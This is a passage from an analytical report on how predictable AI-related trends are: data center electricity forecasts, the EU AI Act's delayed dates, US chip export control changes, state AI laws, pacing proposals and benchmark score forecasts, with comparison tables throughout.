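*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report funded by Nvidia, gives the history of the second factor. The energy efficiency of computing at full output doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000, and about every 2.6 years after that. At the slower rate, electricity use stays flat if computing work grows about 31% a year. The table shows electricity use after five years as a multiple of its starting level.

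| Yearly growth in computing work | Efficiency doubles every 2.6 years | Efficiency doubles every 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 31% | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A forecaster who expects computing work to grow 31% a year when it actually grows 40% is off by a factor of 1.4 after five years. A forecast of the stock of AI chips, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year, would still be excellent with an error that size. For electricity use, the same error is the difference between no growth and a 40% rise, so the forecast would be no better than assuming no change. That assumption is hard to beat in flat periods because efficiency gains offset most of the growth in computing work, leaving little net change to predict.

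Some of the savings that kept electricity use flat also could not be repeated. Companies moved their computing from in-house server rooms to large cloud data centers, which keep machines busier and cool them more efficiently. The server rooms' share of server electricity fell from over 60% in 2014 to nearly 10% in 2023, so there is little left to move. Cooling and other building systems fell from 40% to 30% of all data center electricity. Even eliminating that remaining use, which is impossible, would be a one-time saving of 30%. In 2016 the laboratory credited efficient practices with saving 620 TWh over the decade to 2020, nearly as much as data centers were then expected to use in those years. Masanet and his coauthors claimed only that efficiency could restrain energy use "in the near term". If their 2018 figure and the IEA's later ones are comparable, use doubled between 2018 and 2024.

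The two factors also influence each other. Koomey and colleagues note that AI researchers put all their efficiency gains into more capable models, so electricity use kept rising. They reject the general claim, known as the Jevons paradox, that greater efficiency always leads to more energy use, on the grounds that energy is only one of the costs of computing. Energy is a small part of the cost of AI, since a one-gigawatt load uses about $500 million of electricity a year at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI estimates that the site costs $44 billion to build. A chip that needs half the electricity therefore saves its owner little money, but where power is scarce it lets the owner install twice as many.

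### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Shehabi and colleagues projected in 2024 that US data centers would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Extending the 18% annual growth of 2018 to 2023 would have given about 410 TWh, well inside that range. In the first check of the projection, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, only about 9% more than the earlier figure for 2023. This was at the low end of the range projected for 2024, partly because AI chip shipments had been lower than reported.

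Their new central forecast is nonetheless 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity. Use would have to grow more than 22% a year from 2024 to reach the 2030 figure. The old 18% trend would give about 530 TWh in 2030, near the bottom of their range of 521 to 843 TWh.

Data centers' electricity use depends only loosely on the number of chips. With other assumptions unchanged, forecast use in 2030 rises by 21% if servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle, even with no additional chips. It falls by 9% if AI chips last four years instead of five. Forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 have dropped by as much as half, but expected chip revenue has increased because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. The lower chip count alone was therefore little reason to cut forecasts of electricity use.

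Smith and colleagues base their range on current trends and leave out technological breakthroughs, changes in the market and shortages of grid power. A fall in investment like the one in the telecom crash could therefore push electricity use below their lowest figure.

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Its projection of 945 TWh for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025. Development Docket's *Data Centers Drove Half of All U.S. Electricity Demand Growth in 2025* (2026) cites the IEA's finding that use grew faster than that in 2025, by 17%, and that use by data centers focused on AI grew 50%. If total use kept growing 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

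Extrapolating the growth in total electricity use could still give too low a forecast, because AI-focused data centers are growing fastest and make up a rising share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that they used a fifth of the electricity in 2024. Use by other data centers must then have grown about 9% in 2025. If both growth rates lasted until 2030, the total would be almost 1,500 TWh. The IEA's projection therefore implies that growth at AI-focused data centers will slow considerably, unless their 2024 share was much smaller than a fifth.

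The IEA and Berkeley forecasts also disagree about the United States. In early 2025, the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, two thirds of what Berkeley projected a year later using similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, now gives a range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh. In February 2025, Koomey and colleagues still treated EPRI's highest projection at the time, about 8% of US electricity in 2030, as an upper bound.

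The table compares the forecasts on one scale. The last column shows what a forecast of no change would have scored.

| Forecast | Made | For | Forecast value | Outcome or latest estimate | Outcome ÷ forecast | Outcome ÷ no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, digital share of US electricity | 1999 | 2009 | 50% | 4% to 6% | about 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Andrae and Edler, world | 2015 | 2030 | 2,967 TWh | 945 TWh (IEA projection) | 0.32 | 4.7 |
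| Berkeley laboratory, US | 2016 | 2020 | 73 TWh | 76 to 106 TWh | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Berkeley laboratory, US | 2024 | 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 464 TWh (2026 forecast) | 0.8 to 1.4 | 2.6 |

Nobody meters all the world's data centers, so even figures for past electricity use are estimates. *How much energy do data centers use?* cites figures for 2020 ranging from 196 to 400 TWh. If the higher one is right, use has grown far less since then than the IEA's figures suggest. Totals also depend on what is counted. The Berkeley totals exclude cryptocurrency mining, which the US Energy Information Administration estimated at about 70 TWh in 2023. Including it would have raised that year's total by 40%.

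### Requests to connect

Utilities often plan from the capacity that data center developers have asked to connect to the grid, but even honest requests overstate average use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity, because they need spare equipment and time for maintenance. Their figure of 649 TWh for 2030 equals an average draw of 74 gigawatts, which would require 148 gigawatts of connection capacity.

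Many requests for power never lead to a data center. When a developer applies, the utility studies the effect on its network and includes the application in its forecast. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how some developers apply to several utilities and drop the applications that turn out slow or expensive. A national total can therefore count the same data center several times, even if each utility reports its own queue accurately. Other projects lose their financing, and some that open use less power than planned.

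Suppose ten developers each plan a one-gigawatt site and request power for it from three utilities. The utilities' queues then total 30 gigawatts. If half the sites are built and draw half their capacity on average, the load is 2.5 gigawatts, a twelfth of the queued total.

After the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025, speculative requests dropped out and its queue shrank from 30 to 13 gigawatts, or 43% of its earlier size. Other utilities can't assume that the same share of their queues is serious, because the share of speculative requests depends on how much it costs to apply. A queue can grow because developers submit more duplicate requests, or shrink because a utility starts asking for deposits, without any change in what developers plan to build. Koomey and colleagues report that utilities have begun to assign probabilities to projects at different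 stages, which should help if they update those probabilities when the rules change.

Data center demand can grow rapidly even if many planned projects are delayed or canceled. In an analysis cited by R Street Institute, Goldman Sachs expects 40% to 50% of the capacity due in the next two years to be delayed or canceled, but still expects demand to more than double, from about 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027. Grid connection queues also miss some demand, since a few developers are building their own power plants and may not connect to the grid.

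### How far utilities have raised their forecasts

Koomey and colleagues compared the forecasts of 14 utilities and grid operators, covering about three quarters of US generation, with what happened from 2009 to 2023. Generation rose slowly, and the forecasts were usually too high. In 2023 the forecasts jumped, and the group as a whole expected 26% growth by 2033, or about 2.4% a year. PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia, expected about 30%, and Georgia Power about 75%.

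Forecasters have since predicted faster growth. Figures that Smith and colleagues take from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, imply that US electricity use will grow by about a third between 2024 and 2030, or 5% a year. They calculate that data centers account for only a third of that increase. All other use would have to grow 24% in six years, after almost two decades in which total demand was nearly flat. Growth in other use may appear this high because utilities' forecasts include more data centers than the Berkeley model does. Some of that growth would then come from data centers in the queues. If all other use stayed flat and data centers still used 649 TWh, their share in 2030 would be about 14% instead of 11.8%.

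So far, the 2023 forecasts have not been clearly too high. US electricity demand grew about 2% in 2025, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts growth since November 2022 at more than 4%. But national totals are a poor test of data center forecasts. Koomey and colleagues found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity use up to 2023, even though data centers had added about 100 TWh in the previous five years. That increase was only about 2.5% of national use, so a mild winter or savings elsewhere could offset it.

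Local forecasts are even harder. A project that moves from Georgia to Ohio makes two utilities' forecasts wrong, even though the national total stays the same. At least nine states have considered repealing the tax breaks that attract data centers, and New York has considered a one-year moratorium on large ones. EPRI's modeling suggests data centers could use nearly 60% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, but the upper end of its range for data center growth is more than twice the lower end.

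Utilities have overbuilt on a confident forecast before. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, after electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, planners there predicted shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend, demand fell far short of the forecast, and the Supply System completed only one plant. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest public bond failure in US history. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors. Any rule that estimates noise from past data would have given a narrow error range after two decades of steady growth, and that range would have been useless once the trend broke.

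Underestimating demand can cause blackouts. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had allowed for, and nearly half a million people lost power. Utilities can't wait until they are certain of demand, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, while a data center often takes one or two. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends making developers pay deposits and pay for power they reserved but did not use, which shifts more of the cost of a wrong forecast to the companies whose plans it was based on.

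Forecasters in Texas expect the state's annual electricity use to more than double between 2025 and 2035. That is growth of at least 7% a year, the rate that planners in the Northwest had assumed. Those planners were extending a 20-year trend, whereas the Texas forecast depends on data centers that developers mostly haven't built yet.

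## Laws and export controls

A law stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas electricity use rises gradually from month to month. How often a law changes depends partly on who has to agree. The European Union's AI Act came with a published timetable, and changing that timetable requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The US government controls exports of AI chips through regulations that it can rewrite without Congress's approval.

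### Why policy stays put and then jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described how policy usually stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes quickly. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term palaeontologists use for the same pattern in the evolution of species. Most policy questions are handled by a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups who share a view of the issue and have little reason to change it. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues at once, so pressure for change may build for years without effect. Then an accident, an election or new evidence alters how people see the issue. Opponents take it to a court or another committee where the original group has less influence, the attention attracts more attention, and policy changes a great deal in a short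 time.

Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission and a single committee of Congress promoted it almost without opposition. By the mid-1970s, critics were challenging it in the courts, the states and other congressional committees, and Congress had abolished the commission.

In later work on US budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found that tiny and huge yearly changes were both far more common than a normal distribution would produce, while moderate changes were rarer. A forecaster who always predicts no change will therefore usually be right but sometimes badly wrong. The theory describes how changes are distributed, not when they will happen, but it does suggest watching for signs of pressure, such as lawsuits and missed deadlines.

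Suppose a set of rules has a 15% chance of a major change each year, independent of earlier years. It then has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of lasting five years without one. The table compares the expected Brier scores of someone who always predicts no change and someone who knows the true probability.

| Horizon | Chance of a change | Error of "no change" | Error of the true probability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
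| 1 year | 15% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 years | 56% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 years | 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

A forecast of "no change" in the law is very hard to beat over one year, even for someone who knows the true yearly rate of change. Over five years that forecast is wrong more often than right, and anyone with a decent estimate of the yearly rate should beat it easily. Most arguments about whether law is predictable confuse these two horizons.

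### When the AI Act would arrive

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. That month, Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) noted that the rules would apply two years after adoption, which could be as early as 2024. In *The EU's proposed AI Regulation*, written while the Act was a draft, the law firm Freshfields expected negotiations to take 18 to 24 months and thought the rules could "theoretically" apply from early or mid 2024. The firm's figures are inconsistent, since 18 to 24 months of negotiations followed by a two-year wait would end in late 2024 or 2025.

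Negotiators reached a provisional deal on December 9, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost 32 months after the proposal, or 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as Freshfields had forecast. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, had taken about 47 months to reach the same stage and could have served as a simple baseline at the time. That baseline would have been too long by about the same factor as the middle of Freshfields' range was too short, so the two were about equally accurate.

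Forecasts became much more accurate once the text was settled. On the day of Parliament's vote in March 2024, Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) forecast publication in May and the first bans in December. The Act was published in July and the bans started in February 2025, so the wait for the bans was about 1.2 times as long as forecast. In June 2024, when only signatures and publication remained, Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI rulebook to be published in July, enter into force* (2024) predicted that the Act would enter into force in August, and it did so on 1 August.

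### Which of the Act's dates held

The Act set different start dates for different duties. In February 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Next steps* (2024) listed the original intervals: six months after entry into force for the bans, 12 for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), 24 for most high-risk systems and 36 for the rest. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) turned these intervals into calendar dates, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those dates.

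The last column of the table shows the actual or newly scheduled wait divided by the wait first planned. Both waits are counted from August 1, 2024, as if each original date were a forecast made that day.

| Duty | Original date | Actual or new date | Delay | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Feb 2, 2025 | Same | None | 1.0 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Aug 2, 2025 | Same | None | 1.0 |
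| Commission's power to fine those developers | Aug 2, 2026 | Same | None | 1.0 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and chatbots | Aug 2, 2026 | Same | None | 1.0 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on sale | Aug 2, 2026 | Dec 2, 2026 | 4 months | 1.2 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | 2 months | 1.3 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Aug 2, 2027 | Aug 2, 2028 | 12 months | 1.3 |
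| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | Aug 2, 2026 | Aug 2, 2027 | 12 months | 1.5 |
| Other high-risk systems | Aug 2, 2026 | Dec 2, 2027 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | Feb 2, 2026 | Draft May 2026, final due by Aug 2027 | Up to 18 months | Up to 2.0 |
| Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | Feb 2, 2026 | Sept 2, 2027 | 19 months | 2.1 |

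A forecast of no change to the timetable would thus have been exactly right for four of these duties but poor for the high-risk rules, which are the largest part of the Act. The dates for high-risk systems could move again.

Public bodies were late with all their tasks (the code, the sandboxes, the guidelines and the template). Companies' duties slipped mainly where they depended on such work. EU legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities for the heavier burden on companies. But the bans and the duties for general-purpose models started on time despite late preparation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans began, and the code of practice about three weeks before the general-purpose duties began. The high-risk rules were delayed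 because the standards weren't close to ready.

Outsiders could see this well in advance. Euronews (2025) quoted a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, in April as saying that the standards were "not mandatory" and that companies could build high-risk systems without them. The standards bodies then missed a deadline in autumn 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, and aimed for the end of 2026, months after the duties were supposed to begin. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in February 2026 it missed its own deadline for the high-risk guidelines, for the second time according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The German lawyer Joerg Heidrich, cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, called a postponement inevitable because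 the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet.

In late 2025, the statute still scheduled the high-risk rules for August 2026, but a forecaster who checked on the standards would have expected a delay. The delay was not legally settled until the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have started.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because legislators set fixed dates instead of tying them to the standards. This is sensible advice for a company that would face fines, but it is weak evidence that the dates will hold, since the original dates were fixed too. Whether the standards appear by the end of 2026 is a better indicator. If they do, companies will have about 11 months to apply them. Pressure for further changes may also continue. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock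 and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment bought time but made only cosmetic changes.

### What a delay changes

The delay has a larger effect than its length suggests, because the high-risk rules don't apply to most systems already on the market when the rules take effect. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes former negotiator Laura Caroli as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2, 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its maker substantially altered it. The amendment applies this exemption to each type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

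Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned Soares that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. If they do, the 16-month delay will permanently affect the systems launched in those months.

Other parts of the Act kept their dates but changed in substance. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to support the development of that knowledge. Legislators also added a ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Future of Privacy Forum nonetheless concludes that the law's core obligations and philosophy are intact. So the question "Will the EU substantially change the AI Act by the end of 2026?" could have resolved either way, depending on whether whoever wrote it cared about dates, wording or overall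 structure.

The duties for developers of general-purpose models are probably the most relevant to the pace of AI progress, and they started on time. The high-risk rules mostly affect how companies sell and use AI, so their delay affects adoption and revenue more than training runs.

### US controls on chip exports

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules on chip exports, usually on security grounds. The table lists the main changes for AI chips and how long each version lasted. Each duration runs from the public announcement (for the H20 in April 2025, from the government's notice to Nvidia), because companies react before a rule takes effect.

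| Date | Change | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and licensing extends to more countries | 15 months |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" sets up licensing for the whole world, with countries in tiers | 3 months |
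| April 2025 | The government requires a license to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | 1 month |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it won't enforce the diffusion rule | 2 months |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it will grant H20 licenses | 5 months |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the faster H200 to approved customers in China | 11 months |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote use of chips and formally ends most of the diffusion rule | Still in force |

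The controls changed seven times in the 49 months after the first rule. Each version lasted seven months on average, with a median of five. Four of the changes tightened the controls and three loosened them, so the direction was almost as hard to forecast as the timing.

The process can be very fast. The bureau released its latest rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so the public can comment only after it is in force. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. By contrast, the EU took about eight months to amend the AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers fast.

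The new rule closes a gap in the older controls, which applied to shipments of chips but largely left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a license if they know a data center will provide more than a set limit of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch estimate that this limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

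Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that lawyers had generally expected some of the changes but not others. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so it could revise the rule again soon.

### How the count depends on the question

A forecaster could describe US chip export controls from 2022 to 2026 as either stable or chaotic. The basic requirement to get a license before sending the best chips to China dates from October 2022. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies still needed licenses to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to any firm with a Chinese parent, even through a subsidiary abroad.

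The next table counts changes in four ways. The last three rows are calculated as if changes arrive at random at the average rate since October 2022. The first row has a count of zero, which would imply that no change can ever happen. Its estimate therefore starts by treating every yearly probability of a change as equally likely, then updates on four years without one.

| What counts as a change | Number since October 2022 | Chance of one year without a change | Chance of five |
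|---|---|---|---|
| The end of licensing for the best chips to China | 0 | 83% | 50% |
| An enforced rule that alters which countries need licenses | 2 | 61% | 9% |
| Any entry in the list above | 7 | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| Also lesser rules and official clarifications | At least 11 | 7% | Almost none |

The 11 include controls on memory chips from December 2024, a rule for chip factories from January 2025, the regulation that put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026 and the clarification of May 2026. It is disputed whether the clarification changed anything. Tech Times reports that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licenses, while Trump administration officials questioned whether the gap had ever existed. If it hadn't, the bureau only repeated the existing rule.

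Law firms also disagree on how many countries the November rule added. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts five, on top of about 40 that already needed licenses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as new, although the 2023 rules already covered the country group to which it belongs.

A rule can remain in the regulations without being enforced, as the diffusion rule did. It was there for 22 months, but the department announced after four months that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule states that it "has never been enforced". Someone who predicted in January 2025 that the rule would still exist a year later was right, but a chip exporter who relied on that forecast would have prepared for licensing requirements that were never enforced.

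The table's assumption that changes occur at random at a constant rate is also doubtful. Five of the seven changes came in 2025, the first year of a new administration, and none came in 2024. At an average of 1.75 changes a year, the chance of five or more in a given year is only about 3%. A forecaster would do better to raise the estimated risk around a change of president, which happens on a known date, and lower it at other times. The record includes only one change of president, which is too few to estimate how large these adjustments should be.

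Some changes also undo earlier ones. The H20 needed no special license in March 2025, became subject to one in April, and by August was available to Chinese buyers again, though with licenses and other conditions. Forecasting the April change mattered a great deal to anyone planning deliveries in May, but a year-end forecast that missed the whole episode could still have been roughly right. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend since 2022 as clear, with the bureau expanding the controls "in fits and starts". That fairly describes the controls on equipment and remote access, but the H200 decision shows that the limit on chips can also loosen.

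### State laws with fixed start dates

Most AI laws in the United States are state laws, and their text usually includes a start date. Five of the better-known ones were due to take effect at almost the same time.

| Law | Signed | Original start | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, high-risk systems | May 2024 | February 2026 | In August 2025, legislators moved it to June 2026 |
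| Illinois, AI in employment | August 2024 | January 2026 | Held |
| California, labels for AI-generated content | September 2024 | January 2026 | In October 2025, the state moved it to August 2026 |
| Texas, limits on certain uses of AI | June 2025 | January 2026 | Held |
| California, safety rules for frontier developers | September 2025 | January 2026 | Held |

Both states that delayed a law did so less than six months before it was due to take effect. The two delayed laws had lead times of 15 and 20 months, while the Texas law and California's safety law, which were not delayed, had lead times of six and three months. Long lead times may give opponents time to seek changes, or states may choose them for laws that are harder to implement. They don't always lead to delays, since Illinois kept its date after a lead time of 17 months. These are only five laws, chosen because they are well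 known, so they are weak evidence that laws with longer lead times are more likely to be delayed.

Colorado regulates high-risk AI systems similarly to the EU's AI Act, and both governments postponed those rules. California's safety law for frontier developers, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, started on time, as did the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Rules for a handful of large developers are probably easier to put into effect than rules for every company that uses AI to screen applicants.

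Congress can also override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the freeze had passed, it could have affected many states at once. A forecaster who counts 20 stable state laws as 20 independent pieces of evidence is therefore overconfident.

### Too few scored forecasts

The forecasts of the AI Act's progress gave dates without probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasters were well calibrated. The forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment, as well as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, do collect probabilities. But there seems to be no published set of their resolved questions on AI law large enough to compare their forecasts with a forecast of no change.

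The set of questions would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 15% of one-year questions end in a change and a forecaster gives exactly 15% every time. Compared with someone who always says "no change", the forecaster loses 0.0225 points on each question without a change and gains 0.2775 on each question with one. The average gain is only 0.0225 per question, and it varies so much between questions that it would take about 90 independent questions for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A forecaster who could tell which questions were more likely to end in a change would need fewer. Ten questions about the AI Act, most of which depended on the same amendment, would be far too few.

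The closest evidence comes from questions about borders that Tetlock and colleagues scored, on which forecasters did better than a prediction of "no change" at every horizon. That result may not apply well to chip controls, because a few officials can act within days and may not have decided anything when the forecast is made.

### Is law a slow variable?

One argument for treating law as slow-moving is that new laws are hard to pass. The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entering into force, and the 2026 amendment left most of it in place. Companies have also built compliance teams around the existing rules, which gives some of them a reason to resist new ones. The answers to the broadest questions, such as whether the EU will regulate AI or whether exporting the best chips to China requires a license, are the same in late 2026 as they were two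 years earlier.

Much of the case against forecasting laws and export controls years ahead is that their details are hard to predict. To plan production, a chip maker needs to know whether it can sell a particular model to a particular country next quarter, not just that some kind of control will exist. For the H20, the answer changed twice in about three months. Punctuated equilibrium theory gives a second reason for doubt. Under the theory, policy stays stable for long periods once a settled group controls an issue, but AI is a new issue with intense public attention and many officials competing to control it. If AI policy is still in a period of rapid change, rates of change from older fields such as data protection will underestimate how fast it moves.

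Each argument is right about different rules. A forecast that EU rules won't change looks dependable about a year ahead, as long as the necessary standards and authorities are in place, but the same forecast for the details of US chip controls isn't dependable even that far ahead. Forecasters can also treat the rules as a source of error in other forecasts without predicting them exactly. For instance, the range for Nvidia's sales in China should include both a year of unrestricted sales and a year of none.

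### Proposals to pace AI development

A larger legal change would be a rule or agreement that deliberately limits how fast developers build more capable systems. Proposals for such limits became part of the public debate in 2026. The limit could be a cap on training compute, a license for each larger run, or a schedule that several countries agree to follow. Forecasters have no useful base rate for such a limit because governments have never adopted one for AI.

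Pacing matters for forecasting because it would affect several drivers at once. In the earlier example, a developer's effective compute grows 4.4-fold a year. If a pacing rule kept its training spending flat, and fewer experiments slowed its algorithmic progress from 2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, its effective compute would grow about 1.95-fold a year.

| After three years | Without the rule | With the rule | Ratio |
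|---|---|---|---|
| Training spending | 4.9× | 1× | 0.20 |
| Computation per dollar | 2.2× | 2.2× | 1.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 8× | 3.4× | 0.42 |
| Effective compute | 86× | 7.4× | 0.09 |

A forecaster who treated the inputs as independent would expect some errors to cancel, for example if the forecast for spending was too high and the one for algorithms was too low. A pacing rule would push both spending and algorithms below their forecasts, making the combined forecast too high by a factor of about 12.

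The drivers would also respond at different speeds. A cap could almost immediately stop growth in the size of the largest training run. Developers could still use existing chips to serve customers. Cloud companies' spending would probably fall more slowly because they have signed purchase commitments that run for years, and many data centers already under construction would still open. The effect of the rule might not show in the stock of chips or the use of electricity for a year or more.

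How quickly a law could take effect would depend on its form. The US government might be able to restrict some exports within days, while a binding treaty could take years. Some enforcement tools already exist. Under the November 2026 rule, chip suppliers must find out who will use large amounts of computing power in a data center. Katten notes that if the data center refuses to tell them, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Officials wrote this rule to keep computing power from China, but similar checks could help enforce a cap on training. A single developer can pause voluntarily without such checks, but it can resume just as easily.

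If the chance of a binding limit were 5% a year, it would be 14% over three years. Nobody has good grounds for choosing 5% rather than 1% or 15%. At any of these rates, the median forecast for training compute would hardly change, but the low end of the forecast range would have to be far below anything the recent trend suggests.

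## Model releases and capability scores

A developer can hold back a new model at a late stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Forecasting a release date therefore means predicting a company's decision, usually without seeing the test results behind it. Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, depend on the same decisions, because most scores become public only when a model comes out. Even so, the evidence is mixed on whether release dates and benchmark scores are much harder to forecast than chips or spending.

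### Which model leads, and for how long

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, shows a similar pace. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives these record-setting models for the year to March 2026:

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI score | Days until the next record |
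|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 10 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 18 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
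| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5 | 158.6 | |

If someone had always forecast a seven-week wait for the next record, the actual waits would have been 0.3 to 1.2 times as long as forecast. Better models thus arrived fairly regularly, though each led for only a few weeks. It is less certain which model was best. Epoch's interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so that model's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5 could easily be noise.

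These figures also suggest that a pause by one developer can ruin a forecast of that company's release date but have a much smaller effect on a forecast of the best available score. If OpenAI had released nothing during that year and its competitors had released the same models, the record in March 2026 would still have been at least Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. That is 5.5 points below the actual record, or a little over four months of progress at the recent pace.

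Forecasters have also misjudged how far ahead the leading company would be. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario imagined a lead of three to nine months. The group's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

### The same people on scores and revenue

The fairest way to compare fast and slow variables is to ask the same people about both. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that did this, which AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, along with the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters.

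The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column shows how often the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, so a well-calibrated group would score about 80%.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Outcome ÷ no change | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.9 | 87% |
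| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 | 1.5 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 86% |
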